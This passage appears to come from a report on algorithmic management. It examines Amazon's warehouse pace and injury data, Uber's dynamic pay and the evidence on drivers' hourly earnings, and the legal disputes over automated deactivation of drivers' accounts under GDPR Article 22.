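The team estimated that the limit would reduce the risk of musculoskeletal disorders by 19.1 percent. The limit would also cut movements by 19.1 percent, from 2,398 to 1,940, so the team seems to have assumed that risk falls in proportion to repetition. The team also found that every extra 100 items in a shift raised injury risk by 0.7 to 0.9 percent. If these are relative increases, handling 458 fewer items would lower the risk by only 3 or 4 percent. The studies' findings are more consistent on the direction of the effect than on its size.

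To enforce the limit, the team wanted to adapt Mind & Body Moments, a program that offers workers a 30-second stretch or breathing exercise every hour. If someone worked too fast, the new version would have stopped assigning them items until they had rested. Amazon approved a small preliminary trial to check whether the change would disrupt operations. The team had written in advance that the sample would be too small to show any effect on injuries.

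Amazon never imposed the limit. In its reply to the Senate report, it said the pilot had shown the intervention to be ineffective. An Amazon witness in the Washington case said the software could not enforce the limit because of the way it sampled people's work. The trial therefore showed that this tool failed to slow pickers down, but it did not test whether slower work would protect their backs. Amazon could also have lowered its targets. It kept the hourly prompts, although an internal document acknowledged that they had not reduced recorded musculoskeletal disorders. Amazon's knowledge of the risk matters to the argument over whether such a system is misaligned.

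Amazon did use software to reduce strain in another way. Its algorithms now direct workers to pick and stow goods between mid-thigh and shoulder height. Amazon says this has reduced the cumulative force on the lower back by an average of 5 percent and on the shoulder by 7 percent. The change makes each movement easier but does not limit how many movements workers make.

The company also denies that it has fixed quotas. It says it bases expectations on what the team at each site achieves in a given week, so the great majority can meet them. The committee called this a word game, because workers see target rates and the slowest 5 percent in each job risk a warning. Amazon may be right that the targets are not fixed, but some workers will always be in the slowest 5 percent, and a target based on the group's performance rises when the group speeds up, with no limit to keep the pace safe.

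### Choosing a comparison group

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency, requires American employers to report injuries that need more than first aid. In 2023 Amazon's warehouses recorded 6.54 such injuries per 100 full-time workers.

| Comparison group in 2023 | Injuries per 100 workers | Amazon's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouses with 1,000 or more workers | 5.4 | 21 percent higher |
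| All warehouses | 4.8 | 36 percent higher |
| All warehouses except Amazon's | Not stated | Nearly double |

The committee put the gap with all warehouses at 31 percent, although its two figures give 36. Amazon prefers the comparison with large warehouses because its sites average 1,400 workers. But it ran 168 of the country's 255 large warehouses and employed nearly 80 percent of their workers, so its injuries largely determine the average. If Amazon had an injury rate of 6 and its rivals 3, and it employed 80 percent of the workers, the average would be 5.4. Amazon's rate would then be only 11 percent above average, despite being twice its rivals' rate.

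The 28 percent fall that Amazon reports in its recordable injury rate between 2019 and 2023 depends largely on the starting year. The 2019 rate, 9.01, was unusually high, and the 2020 rate, 6.59, was almost the same as the rate in 2023. Amazon argues that speed cannot be causing the injuries because the rate fell while deliveries became faster. But it also attributes the faster deliveries to storing goods closer to customers and handling them fewer times, so delivery times are a poor measure of how fast each picker works.

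Amazon's rate of injuries that cause missed days fell much further, by 75 percent. A firm can lower that rate by moving injured workers to lighter duties. The Nation (2024) reported that the National Employment Law Project, a workers' rights group, found 5.1 transfers to lighter duties per 100 workers at Amazon, compared with 1.6 at other warehouses. An Amazon representative replied that the reporting categories are subjective and that competitors report under different codes.

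### Evidence from outside the studies

Injuries rise when Amazon is busiest. 3E's *Amazon pushes back on report that worker injuries spike during Prime Days*, which describes the committee's interim findings, gives a rate of over 10 recordable injuries per 100 workers in the week of the 2019 Prime Day sale, more than double the industry average. *Same Day Injury*, an analysis of Amazon's OSHA data by the Strategic Organizing Center, a union coalition, found increases of up to 59 percent in the peak periods of 2023. These figures cannot isolate the effect of pace, because busy weeks may also mean longer hours and more inexperienced staff.

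The evidence on robots comes mainly from Amazon. In 2022 its business intelligence team found a strong correlation between productivity and injuries at robotic sites but little or none at several other types. This may be because machines at robotic sites bring each task to a worker who stands in one place and repeats the same movement. However, the analysis did not adjust for workers' length of service, and Amazon does not seem to have followed it up. OSHA's inspectors used a different approach but reached a similar view of the hazard, and they recommended fewer repetitions and more rest at several warehouses.

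The best evidence for Amazon is the Washington case. The state's labour department had accused the company of exposing workers to dangerous repetition and pace at warehouses in DuPont, Kent and Sumner. Judge Stephen Pfeifer, who heard testimony about Soteria, dismissed all four citations in July 2024. A trade group's summary, Washington Retail's *Judge clears Amazon in high-profile warehouse safety probe* (2024), reports that he found no substantial link between high injury rates and specific jobs. The state appeals board upheld the decision that October, and the department planned to appeal to a higher court, according to the Bend Bulletin's *Amazon scores another victory in WA warehouse safety trial* (2024). The judge heard both sides, whereas the committee's staff relied largely on information from workers and the limited material that Amazon released. But he was deciding whether the state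 had proved violations at particular warehouses, so his ruling does not establish that the pace is safe.

### Figures and enforcement in 2025 and 2026

In December 2024, OSHA reached a company-wide settlement of its federal ergonomics cases against Amazon. The settlement includes a $145,000 penalty and meetings twice a year to review injury trends and pilot projects. OSHA may inspect sites and take action if it believes that further feasible measures would reduce the risk. Amazon made $36.9 billion in profit in 2023, so the meetings and inspections are likely to matter more than the fine.

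Amazon promised in 2021 to halve its injury rate by 2025. The Strategic Organizing Center calculated in *Failure to Deliver* (2025) that the 2024 rate was still more than 80 percent above that goal, and that 38 percent of Amazon's American workers were at sites where the injury rate had risen since 2023.

In March 2026, Amazon reported that the recordable injury rate in its American warehouses had fallen 16 percent in 2025 and 39 percent since 2019. Applied to the committee's figure for 2019, the six-year drop would mean about 5.5 injuries per 100 workers. This is an improvement, but it is less than a halving, even measured from the high rate of 2019. The rate of injuries causing missed days did not change in 2025, and musculoskeletal disorders still made up more than half of recordable injuries across the company.

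OSHA extended its special inspection programme for warehouses by five years, as Occupational Health & Safety's *OSHA Renews Warehouse Safety Emphasis Program and Expands Inspection Guidance* (2026) reported in August. In October a coalition of labour and community groups asked New York's labour department to investigate Amazon, according to the Teamsters' *Coalition Demands New York Department of Labor Investigate Amazon Safety Violations* (2026). Union members at one New York warehouse have since won a state investigation of their site, according to the Open Society Foundations' *How Union Members Organized to Hold Amazon Accountable*.

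## Uber: software that sets pay and offers trips

Uber's software controls drivers' work mostly through money. Unlike a warehouse picker, who works a fixed shift and takes each item as it comes, an Uber driver can log on at any hour and turn down any trip, and no supervisor questions a slow afternoon. The software chooses which trips to offer each driver and, now that the company has dropped its published rates, prices each trip separately.

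### How a trip reaches a driver

Uber's software used to match passengers with drivers mainly by location and estimated arrival time. Campaigners for drivers say the matching has since become much more complex, as Richardson (2026) reports in *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay*. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025), a study of British drivers, includes a 2024 remark to investors by Uber's chief executive, who said the company was targeting trips at drivers according to their preferences and behaviour, or "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver".

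The chosen driver sees an offer and a countdown. Mehmet, a London driver, gets about six seconds to decide, according to *The human price of dynamic pay* (2026), a collection of 11 workers' accounts from the TUC, Britain's trade union federation. The American version of the offer shows the driver's pay and the pickup and drop-off locations. Most drivers used to learn these only after accepting, and The Markup's *Secretive Algorithm Will Now Determine Uber Driver Pay in Many Cities* (2022) notes that drivers had been asking for the information. In this respect the new offers gave them more discretion.

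Uber's trip offers in Britain don't show drivers what the passenger is paying. Uber also removed that figure from drivers' weekly reports and barred them from asking passengers about it. Since around the end of 2024, the app has shown drivers Uber's average share for the week, but not its share of each trip.

Drivers may refuse offers, but several features of the app make refusing costly or worrying. One is the bonus for completing a set number of trips. *The House Always Wins*, by the American legal scholar Veena Dubal, describes a driver called Domingo who needed one more trip, his 96th, to earn $100. A driver in that position has little reason to refuse the next trip, even a bad one. Passengers' ratings also matter, since drivers with a low average can lose their accounts.

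The app also records how many offers each driver accepts. In a workshop that Binns and colleagues ran with 15 drivers, one described refusing two trips, getting no more offers and wondering, "Is the system trying to ignore me?" Neither their study nor the TUC's accounts show that refusing trips leads to fewer offers, but drivers who cannot rule it out have a reason to accept trips they would rather refuse. Khurram, another London driver in the TUC collection, accepts nearly everything because somebody else will take the trip if he doesn't.

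### From a published rate to dynamic pay

When Uber launched in Britain, the fare depended on the trip's distance and duration, and the company kept a fixed share, 20 percent at first and later 25. Drivers could check their pay, and unions could dispute the rate. In June 2022 the App Drivers and Couriers Union complained that fares in central London had fallen to £1.06 per mile and 10p per minute, and demanded £2.50 and 20p, according to Computer Weekly.

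Uber replaced this system in stages. In 2020 it began fixing prices before each trip, according to Worker Info Exchange International's *Has Uber’s dynamic pay cut into your livelihood?*, a recruiting page for a lawsuit against the company. The page dates variable commissions in Britain to 2022, whereas Binns and colleagues date dynamic pricing to its announcement in London in February 2023. By that summer it covered the whole country. The passenger's price and the driver's pay now vary independently, depending on the locations, the time, the likelihood that either side will cancel and other factors that Uber does not disclose.

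In an invented example, a trip covers 10 miles in 40 minutes, at rates of £1.60 per mile and 20p per minute. The published fare is £16 for distance plus £8 for time. The table compares this fare with one on a busy evening, when Uber charges the passenger a quarter more.

| | Published rate | Published rate, busy evening | Dynamic pay, busy evening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger pays | £24.00 | £30.00 | £30.00 |
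| Driver receives | £18.00 | £22.50 | £16.50 |
| Uber keeps | £6.00 | £7.50 | £13.50 |
| Uber's share | 25% | 25% | 45% |

When drivers received a fixed share of the fare, a higher fare always raised their pay. Under dynamic pay, the passenger can pay £6 more while the driver gets £1.50 less, and the driver sees only the offer of £16.50. Uber can also make a loss on a trip, for example by charging the passenger £20 and paying the driver £21, and Binns and colleagues found real trips of this kind.

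Under dynamic pay, a driver who uses judgment and takes a longer route may also go unpaid for the extra miles. Passengers hurrying to catch a flight sometimes ask Mehmet to take the M25, the motorway around London, which is longer than the app's route but faster. If this added four miles to the invented trip and saved five minutes, the published rate would have raised the fare by £5.40, of which the driver would have kept £4.05. Mehmet says that Uber has repeatedly refused to pay him for the extra miles.

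An Uber spokesperson told The Markup that upfront fares in America gave drivers "more control and choice", and that the company would balance payments by paying less for long trips and more for short ones. Drivers could have used the old rate card to check whether this trade was fair, but without it they would need records of many trips, preferably including other drivers'.

### What 258 drivers' records show

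Binns and colleagues collected Uber's trip and payment records with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps drivers use their legal right to a copy of the data a company holds about them. The requests produced records of more than 1.5 million trips by 258 drivers between 2016 and 2024. Uber typically sent 40 to 45 files per driver, without a number linking each trip to its payment, so the researchers matched trips to payments by time. The study therefore does not depend on what drivers remember earning.

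Hourly pay depends on which hours count. Uber counts the time from accepting a trip to dropping off the passenger. A British employment tribunal also counted the time a driver spends logged on and available, and the Supreme Court upheld that view in 2021. The table shows average pay in the years before and after dynamic pricing began, adjusted for inflation but not for costs such as fuel and insurance.

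| Hours counted | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| From acceptance to drop-off (Uber) | £37.01 | £35.91 | −3% |
| All time logged on and available (tribunal) | £22.20 | £19.06 | −14% |

The gap between the two falls suggests that drivers lost pay mainly because they spent more of their logged-on time waiting. Dividing the second row by the first implies that they were on a trip or heading to one for about 60 percent of that time before the change and 53 percent after it. Had that share stayed at 60 percent, pay per logged-on hour would have fallen by about 70p instead of £3.14. Drivers in the workshop blamed the extra waiting on Uber's recruitment of thousands of new drivers, which costs the company little because it does not pay them to wait. Dynamic pricing may also have added to the waiting if higher fares put passengers off, but the data cannot separate these causes.

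The change in Uber's share is easier to link to the new pricing, because the share had previously been fixed. Under the new pricing, the average was still 25 percent, as Uber had said, but the median was 29 percent, and on some trips Uber kept more than half. Its share also tended to be larger on more expensive trips, so the average across trips understates its share of total fares. For example, if Uber keeps 45 percent of a £30 fare and 35 percent of a £20 fare, and loses 5 percent on a £10 fare, its average share is 25 percent, but it has kept £20 of the £60 that passengers paid, or a third.

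Binns and colleagues also estimate that Uber's hourly revenue after paying the driver rose by 38 percent, from £8.47 between 2020 and early 2022 to £11.70 between March 2023 and October 2024. These figures appear to be unadjusted for inflation. British consumer prices rose by about a fifth between the midpoints of the two periods, so inflation probably accounts for around half of the increase.

Of the 114 drivers whose data covered both the year before and the year after the change, 93 earned less per hour and 21 earned more. The group's average hourly pay fell from £18.52 to £17.07. The study plots the drivers whose pay rose separately from those whose pay fell and shows the two groups diverging after the change, but groups sorted this way would diverge whatever the cause. Drivers whose pay rose tended to accept slightly more of the trips they were offered. Drivers who suspect that Uber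 rewards acceptance might see this as confirmation, but accepting more trips also reduces waiting time, which could itself raise hourly pay.

To measure how predictable pay was, Binns and colleagues trained linear regression models on more than 60 features of each trip, such as distance and time of day, to predict drivers' pay in later years. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no better than always guessing the average, and a negative score means worse. Models trained on 2021 data scored 0.84 on trips from 2022, but models trained on 2022 data scored −54 on trips from 2023. The researchers conclude that what drivers had learned over the years about which trips paid well may no longer have helped them.

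The finding about how predictable earnings are is the weakest. Models trained on 2017 data scored 0.79 on 2023, and those trained on 2019 data scored 0.83 on 2024, even though the new pricing was introduced in between. Scores that vary so widely may reflect unstable models as much as changes in pay. Models trained on 2023 data also scored 0.89 on 2024, so pay under the new system followed a pattern that could be learned with enough data. The TUC therefore overstates the result when it says that researchers could no longer predict earnings from past patterns. However, an individual driver has far less data than the researchers and must also guess which trips will come.

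The sample is also a problem. Britain has about 100,000 Uber drivers, and these 258 volunteered through an organisation that campaigns against the company's practices. Drivers whose pay has dropped have more reason to ask for their data, which may exaggerate the fall. The study may also understate the fall, because the drivers who lost most may have quit before they could appear in both years. The sample is close to the wider workforce in its share of men and only slightly younger, but its members may still have fared worse than other drivers. The study also has no comparison group, so it cannot show that dynamic pricing caused the fall in hourly pay. The findings on Uber's share are more reliable, since a fixed 25 percent cannot have produced splits of 50 percent, whoever volunteered.

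### Uber's reply and the claims of 2026

Uber said it did not recognise the study's figures. In a statement quoted in TaxiPoint's *Uber rejects University of Oxford study* (2025), it said British drivers had earned over £1 billion between January and March 2025, up from a year earlier, and that each receives a weekly breakdown of how much went to Uber and how much to the driver. Total earnings can rise while hourly pay falls if more people drive or drivers work longer, and the statement gives no hourly figure. Uber could settle much of the argument by publishing an hourly figure for all its drivers, on both definitions of working time.

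Uber also said that it guarantees every driver at least the national living wage, Britain's legal minimum for most adults, according to GPA's *Uber drivers’ earnings cut after changes to ‘dynamic pricing’ algorithm*. However, Computer Weekly reported that Uber applied this guarantee only to time assigned to trips.

In September 2026, Worker Info Exchange International brought a collective action against Uber in Amsterdam on behalf of drivers in seven European countries. Richardson reports that Oxera, an economics consultancy commissioned by the claimants, estimated that dynamic pay had cost affected British drivers an average of £5,300 a year since 2021 and had lowered their hourly pay by £3.44 in real terms. Oxera put Dutch drivers' losses at €7,500 a year since 2022 and €7.15 an hour. The British hourly figure is close to the £3.14 fall in Binns and colleagues' study, but the periods differ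 and the two estimates are not fully independent, since related organisations helped to produce both. Uber will be able to challenge Oxera's work in court.

Evidence on Uber's share of fares in America is more limited. *Uber now keeps about half the fare in a lot of cities* (Mark, 2026) describes an analysis by Len Sherman of Columbia University in which the company's share passed 50 percent this year. Sherman analyzed about 50,000 trips, but they came from only three drivers, in Dallas, Miami and Tampa. Uber attributes its rising share to insurance costs, according to *Uber's Rising Rideshare Fares Aren't Helping Its Drivers With Inflation* (Chemello, 2026). Uber's share is not all profit, since it has to cover insurance, but Chemello doubts that insurance explains the whole increase.

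### What drivers gain from choosing their hours

Uber's main defence is flexibility, and economists have found strong evidence for it. In *The Value of Flexible Work* (2019), Chen, Chevalier and colleagues estimated drivers' reservation wages from records of their hours and hourly earnings. A reservation wage is the least a person would accept for working a particular hour, and it changes with childcare, tiredness or another job. A driver's surplus is the amount by which their pay exceeds their reservation wage.

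Suppose that a driver expects to earn £16 in any hour, and her reservation wages for four hours of the day are £8, £12, £20 and £30. If she can choose her hours, she drives for the first two and gains £12 (£8 plus £4). A fixed shift covering the first three hours would leave her with a gain of £8, because she loses £4 on the third. She would turn down a four-hour shift, since it would leave her £6 worse off. Chen and colleagues estimate that drivers gain more than twice as much from Uber's arrangement as they would from less flexible ones, and that drivers would cut their hours by more than two-thirds if they had to work inflexible hours for the same pay.

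These large effects were inferred from when people actually drove, not from what they said about flexibility, but they do not justify dynamic pay. The working paper dates from 2017, when Uber still paid by time and distance, so drivers already had this flexibility under a published rate. Dynamic pay may reduce the value of that flexibility, because drivers need some idea of what each hour will pay to choose the best ones. The estimate also assumes that an inflexible job would pay no more than Uber does, but some employers with fixed shifts do pay more, partly to make up for the hours.

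Mehmet calls flexibility "a big hype", because he has to work when passengers want to travel or he earns nothing. He compares himself to a restaurant that could open at night but has to open when people want to eat. Many self-employed people could say the same, but a restaurant owner also decides the menu and the prices, whereas Uber's software sets Mehmet's pay and determines which trips he is offered.

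Drivers have much less discretion once they log on, as the table shows.

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| When to start and stop | The driver |
| Which trips the driver can choose from | The software |
| Whether to accept a trip | The driver, in seconds and without knowing the passenger's fare |
| What the trip pays | The software, before the driver accepts |
| Which route to take | The driver, who may get nothing for extra miles |

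In line with Karasek's advice, a survey of drivers would need to ask about hours and pay separately.

Drivers' control over their hours may also depend on waiting time being unpaid. A report from the consultancy Analysis Group treats when the living-wage clock should start as the key unresolved issue in drivers' status as workers. If Uber had to pay for waiting, it would have a reason to limit how many people log on at quiet times, and drivers would lose some freedom to choose their hours. Not all drivers would mind. One participant in Binns and colleagues' workshop wanted Uber to advise drivers on which hours to work so that they would spend less time waiting.

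### Is individually varied pay unfair in itself?

Dubal objects to dynamic pay whether or not it lowers average earnings. *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* (2023), based on several years of fieldwork among on-demand workers who were organising, describes firms that use detailed data to set hourly pay that is unpredictable, variable and personal to each worker. She compares this to price discrimination, in which a shop charges customers different prices for the same thing. She objects partly on the principle of equal pay for equal work, since two equally skilled drivers may earn different amounts for the same job at the same time, for reasons neither can see. She also argues that workers need to be able to calculate their pay, because otherwise they cannot tell whether effort will be rewarded. She calls the result "gamblification", and several drivers in the TUC's collection use the same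 image. Mohammed says he puts in his time "hoping for a jackpot".

Economists have an answer, though they concede part of her point. Kala (2025) compares personalised wages to first-degree price discrimination, in which a seller charges each buyer the most they would pay. In standard theory this is efficient, because every sale that could benefit both sides takes place, but the seller captures the gains. By analogy, personalised pay could increase the number of worthwhile trips while moving money from workers to firms.

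Suppose a platform needs drivers for two trips, each worth £20 to it after other costs. One driver would accept £10 and the other would want £18. If the platform must pay both the same, it does best to offer £10 and run one trip, for a profit of £10. If it can pay each driver their minimum, it runs both trips and makes £12, but neither driver gets more than their minimum. A rule setting pay at £18 would also produce both trips, with the platform making £4 and the first driver getting £8 more than their minimum. Personalised pay is therefore not the only way to get the efficiency gain from the second trip. The right figure for the rule is difficult to find, however, and at £21 the platform would run no trips.

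Dubal's critics can also point out that pay often varies between individuals. Two colleagues in an office may earn different salaries because one negotiated harder, and many people regard that as unfortunate but not scandalous. But the office workers know their salaries before they start, and their pay next month won't depend on how quickly they answered an email. This comparison suggests that the objection is based more on secrecy and constant change than on variation. If Uber published a formula with higher pay for night trips, drivers' earnings would still vary, but drivers could check the formula, plan around it and complain about it.

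It is also unclear how far Uber tailors pay to individual drivers. Binns and colleagues show that Uber's share varies from trip to trip and that drivers' earnings diverged, but they do not show that the software offers two drivers different pay for the same trip because of who they are. The chief executive's remark to investors hints at this, but it could refer mainly to which trips a driver sees. Equitable Growth's *Algorithmic wage discrimination requires policy solutions* cites Uber's own research, which found that drivers who work longer hours typically earn less per hour. The software might pay less to people who depend on the work, but people who drive for twelve hours also work through more slow hours.

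The TUC says a union has no wage rate to negotiate over, a problem that would remain even if the software treated every driver alike. In 2022 the drivers' union could demand £2.50 per mile, but now it would have to bargain over a system whose inputs it doesn't know. One compromise would be for Uber to publish a minimum rate per mile and per minute and let the software pay more. Drivers could then check whether they had received the minimum, and Uber could still raise pay to get cars to a busy station.

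## Dismissal by software: when a driver's account is closed

Uber drivers can refuse any trip, but they need an account to be offered trips. Platforms call closing or suspending an account "deactivation". It can last for hours or be permanent, and it immediately stops the driver's income from the platform. Self-employed drivers usually have no legal protection against unfair dismissal, so the platform's own procedure is often the only one they have.

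### From the flag to the appeal

A deactivation usually starts when software flags a driver. Sterling (2026) reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that Uber's systems in Europe have flagged drivers who seemed to take needless detours to inflate fares, or to accept trips without intending to complete them. Software can also flag a low average rating, a selfie that doesn't match the photo on file or a document that looks forged. A deactivation can also start with a complaint from a passenger, who doesn't work for the platform.

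The platform may block an account without notifying the driver first. *New Report Reveals Uber and Lyft's 'Unfair' Driver Deactivation Practices* (Khafagy, 2025) describes an analysis of nearly 350 surveys that the New York Taxi Workers Alliance collected from deactivated drivers. Among these drivers, 70 percent of those locked out of Uber and 76 percent of those locked out of Lyft had received no prior notice.

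Drivers whose accounts are closed often get little explanation. *The Algorithmic-Human Manager* (2026), a study of gig work in India, describes one-line banners that cite a "policy violation" without evidence, and appeals that workers can reach only after several taps. It proposes a notice that names the clause the worker broke, shows timestamped evidence and puts an appeal button on the same screen. This should not be hard for platforms, since their software has already stored the trip.

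*The Gig Trap* (2025), a Human Rights Watch report on seven platforms, surveyed 127 workers in Texas. Forty had lost access to an account at least once. Most of the 40 had received no explanation or an inadequate one, and almost all had struggled to understand how to appeal. Workers generally appeal through the app or by email to call centre staff, who have little authority to overturn the decision.

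*Uber deactivation blunder* (Knowles and Green, 2026) describes a Chicago-area case in which Uber closed the account of Aiesha, a single mother, for allegedly submitting fake documentation. She had sent a temporary driving licence downloaded from a state government website, and Uber rejected it again when she resubmitted it. She phoned about eight times. The first three representatives told her that an AI system had flagged the licence and that they would pass it to someone to look at. She could not show it to anyone in person. Her electronic appeal failed, and submitting her new permanent licence did not help either.

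Days after a television station contacted Uber, the company reopened Aiesha's account, apologised and paid her an estimate of three months' lost earnings. It said that a human reviewer, not AI, had mistakenly judged her licence fraudulent. Uber says people carry out all its fraud reviews, though some incorporate AI. If that is true, human review did not prevent a mistake that a call to the office that issued the licence would probably have caught.

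### What Article 22 prohibits

In European law, much depends on whether a person makes the decision to close an account. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions, which in principle amounts to a ban. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) lists the conditions: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated data processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. Closing a driver's account clearly has such effects, since it ends a contract and an income, so companies and drivers mostly argue about whether the decision was solely automated.

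The ban does not apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on the contract or on consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, state their case and contest the decision. It must also tell people that it makes automated decisions and give them meaningful information about the logic behind them.

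A company cannot escape Article 22 by having an employee click "approve". European regulators' guidelines require a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision, as Metikoš (2023) explains in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a Dutch commentary on the Uber and Ola cases. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring firm. It ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if it is decisive in whether a bank grants a loan. According to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), this applies even if a bank employee has real power to decide otherwise.

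### The Amsterdam judgments

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided three cases that drivers from Britain and Portugal had brought against Uber and Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company. Worker Info Exchange, the non-profit that later helped to collect the British pay records, supported the drivers.

The main case on dismissal involved four Uber drivers. According to *Uber judgment*, a commentary by the law firm BDK Advokati, each driver received a message saying that Uber had closed their account for fraud and that the decision was final. Only one message described what the driver had supposedly done.

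Uber said that software called ERAF looked for fraud using dozens of rules, and that two members of its risk team then made the decision. Internal protocols required them to consider facts and circumstances beyond the software's signal. In 2021 a lower court had accepted this account. De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber* reports that the two employees had to agree, which the court regarded as meaningful human intervention.

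The appeal court wanted evidence that the review had made a difference. Uber did not explain the qualifications of the review team in Krakow or how its members had influenced the outcome. Nobody had spoken to three of the four drivers. WageIndicator's case summary *April 2023* reports that Uber could not cite examples or numbers of cases in which staff had contacted a blocked driver and based their decision on the conversation. The court concluded that Uber had not shown the review to be "much more than a purely symbolic act". The fourth driver lost because Uber had interviewed that driver before closing the account, which made actual human intervention plausible.

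The court found that Uber, which had the records, had failed to show that the Krakow staff did more than approve whatever the software proposed, but it did not establish that this was all they did. Even if the reviewers were careful, not talking to the driver was a serious flaw. Fraud software could easily flag Mehmet, the London driver whose passengers sometimes ask for the longer but faster M25, for padding a fare. Two conscientious employees with the same route data would see the same detour, and only Mehmet or the passenger could explain it.

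The court ordered Uber to disclose the factors behind its decisions to close the three accounts and, at an aggregate level, how much weight each factor carried. Ola had to explain the "fraud probability scores" and earnings profiles that it kept on drivers. Both companies argued that they had trade secrets to protect. The court replied that this could not justify withholding everything, since they could explain part of the system and still protect the rest.

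Metikoš considers the result only a partial victory, because the court limited the right to an explanation to fully automated decisions. A driver may therefore be entitled to less information about the software if a person seriously considered the case than if the software alone decided on the dismissal. Metikoš prefers the Austrian data protection authority's earlier, broader reading of the same provision.

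### The penalty and the €825 million fine

In October 2023 the Amsterdam District Court found that Uber had still not complied in the case of two drivers. Uber had supplied more detail about the human review but nothing about the automated part. The court ordered it to pay €584,000, a penalty of €4,000 a day for 146 days, and the daily penalty continued to accrue. According to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties*, an account by the drivers' union ADCU, the judge wrote that Uber might be deliberately withholding information to avoid revealing its business model. Uber maintained that human teams had reviewed the decisions and that it had to protect its trade secrets.

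A much larger case began with a complaint that a French human rights group lodged in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 drivers. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for its conduct between 2018 and 2022. The table compares Uber's reply with the findings as CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) and Sterling describe them.

| Kind of deactivation | The regulator's finding | Uber's position |
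|---|---|---|
| Temporary | Software alone, for suspected fraud or low ratings | Most were brief |
| Permanent, for low ratings | Software alone in some cases | Never automated |
| Permanent, for suspected fraud | Not among the violations described | A person reviewed every case |

The fine therefore concerns cases in which, according to the regulator, no person reviewed the decision. The Amsterdam court had faced the harder question of how to judge a review that a person did carry out. In 2025 the Dutch authority proposed in draft guidance, as summarised by PPC Land, that reviewers must have real authority to overrule the software and must use it when the case calls for it.

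Uber has appealed and says it ended the practices years ago. The fine may not stand, since companies have overturned or are challenging close to 40 percent of GDPR fines by value. The law is also changing. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) explains that Britain now permits solely automated decisions by default, subject to safeguards that include a right to human intervention. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 so that a company could let software alone make a decision even where a person could have made it.

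### How often platforms get it wrong

Nobody outside the companies knows the error rate. The published figures are mostly about reversals, and they come from very different groups of drivers.

In the Texas survey, nearly half of the 40 deactivated workers said the platform had eventually cleared them. Human Rights Watch takes this as a sign of a high error rate, but its respondents were not a random sample. *Deactivation with and without Representation* (Schwartz, Weber and Brown, 2023) covers Seattle, where a city law gave drivers the right to challenge deactivations from July 2021. The Columbian's *UW study finds racial bias in rideshare driver deactivations* reports that about 80 percent of the drivers the local union helped got their accounts back, after a median of 111 days.

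The New York figures appear to contradict each other. Of 154 surveyed Uber drivers who had appealed, 95 percent were still locked out. But the Independent Drivers Guild, which runs an appeals process with Uber and is partly funded by the company, told Khafagy that it had won reinstatement for more than 4,000 drivers in the previous year, 90 percent of the cases it opened.

| Drivers counted | Share who got their accounts back |
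|---|---|
| Texas workers who had ever lost access | Nearly half |
| Seattle drivers with union help | About 80% |
| New York Uber drivers in the Taxi Workers Alliance survey who appealed | 5% |
| New York cases that the Independent Drivers Guild opened | 90% |

Both New York figures could be accurate. The alliance surveyed deactivated drivers, and those who had quickly returned to work were probably less likely to respond. The guild counted only the cases it took on, which may have included many short suspensions. Uber says it permanently deactivated fewer than 2 percent of its New York drivers in the first half of 2025, a group that Work-Bites' *NYC App-Based Drivers* puts at about 1,500 people.

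A platform can reverse most of the deactivations that drivers appeal even if most of its deactivations are correct. If a platform closed 1,000 accounts, 100 of them by mistake, and 90 of the innocent drivers appealed along with 10 guilty ones, a perfect appeals panel would reverse 90 percent of the appealed closures, although only 10 percent of all closures were wrong. Rao, Dalal and colleagues (2025) write in *FareShare* that platforms overturn 80 percent of deactivations on appeal, citing the Seattle study, but that figure describes drivers who had union support. The reversals do show that mistakes are common enough to fill an appeals system and that the drivers concerned can wait months for a correction.

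Accusations of false documents, like the one against Aiesha, account for a growing share of the ride-hailing deactivations registered with the city of Chicago. Knowles and Green found that the share rose from just under 20 percent in 2024 to almost 32 percent in 2025 and over 41 percent in early 2026. The city's data do not separate real forgeries from mistakes.

### Which decisions need to be fast

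Platforms defend deactivation as a way to protect passengers, and protecting them is a good reason to let software act first in some cases. When a passenger reports that a driver is drunk or has assaulted them, the company can't leave the driver on the road while it arranges a hearing. A failed face check may mean that a stranger is using the account. But an emergency justifies only a temporary block while somebody investigates. Lyft says that its safety team contacts the complainant and any witnesses and examines messages and route data, and that a different member of the team reviews any appeal.

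Fraud is less urgent, because the platform can withhold payment for a disputed trip while it asks the driver about it. The platform has a reason to keep its exact threshold for flagging fraud secret, since people who know it can stay just below it. But telling a driver which trip looked suspicious, and why, reveals much less than publishing the rule.

The case for automatic closure is weakest for low ratings. A driver's average falls over many trips, so there is time to warn the driver and have someone read the complaints. The number of cases is also small. Uber calls the Dutch fine disproportionate partly because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That is about one every three days, few enough for a single employee to review. Even in New York, 1,500 permanent deactivations in six months would be about eight a day. Software may have to sort through far more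 flags than that, but a person can still make the final decision.

Washington State requires an appeal procedure for drivers who lose access for three days or more. If the two sides cannot settle informally, the case goes to a panel that includes a neutral member acceptable to both. The panel applies a "just cause" standard and can award back pay. Seattle's earlier rules base compensation on the driver's average daily earnings over the previous 12 weeks. If the platform neither supplies the earnings figures nor accepts the driver's, the rate is $200 a day. At that rate, compensation for the median Seattle suspension of 111 days would be $22,200.

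Uber's agreement under the state law excludes accusations of fraud, assault, harassment, discrimination and intoxicated driving, according to GeekWire's *Uber inks first-in-the-nation deal with Washington state for driver appeal process*. The exclusion is understandable as a way to keep dangerous people off the road, though a temporary block would do that too. The exclusion denies a neutral hearing to people who face the most damaging accusations. The agreement would not have covered Aiesha or the four Amsterdam drivers, because Uber accused each of them of fraud.

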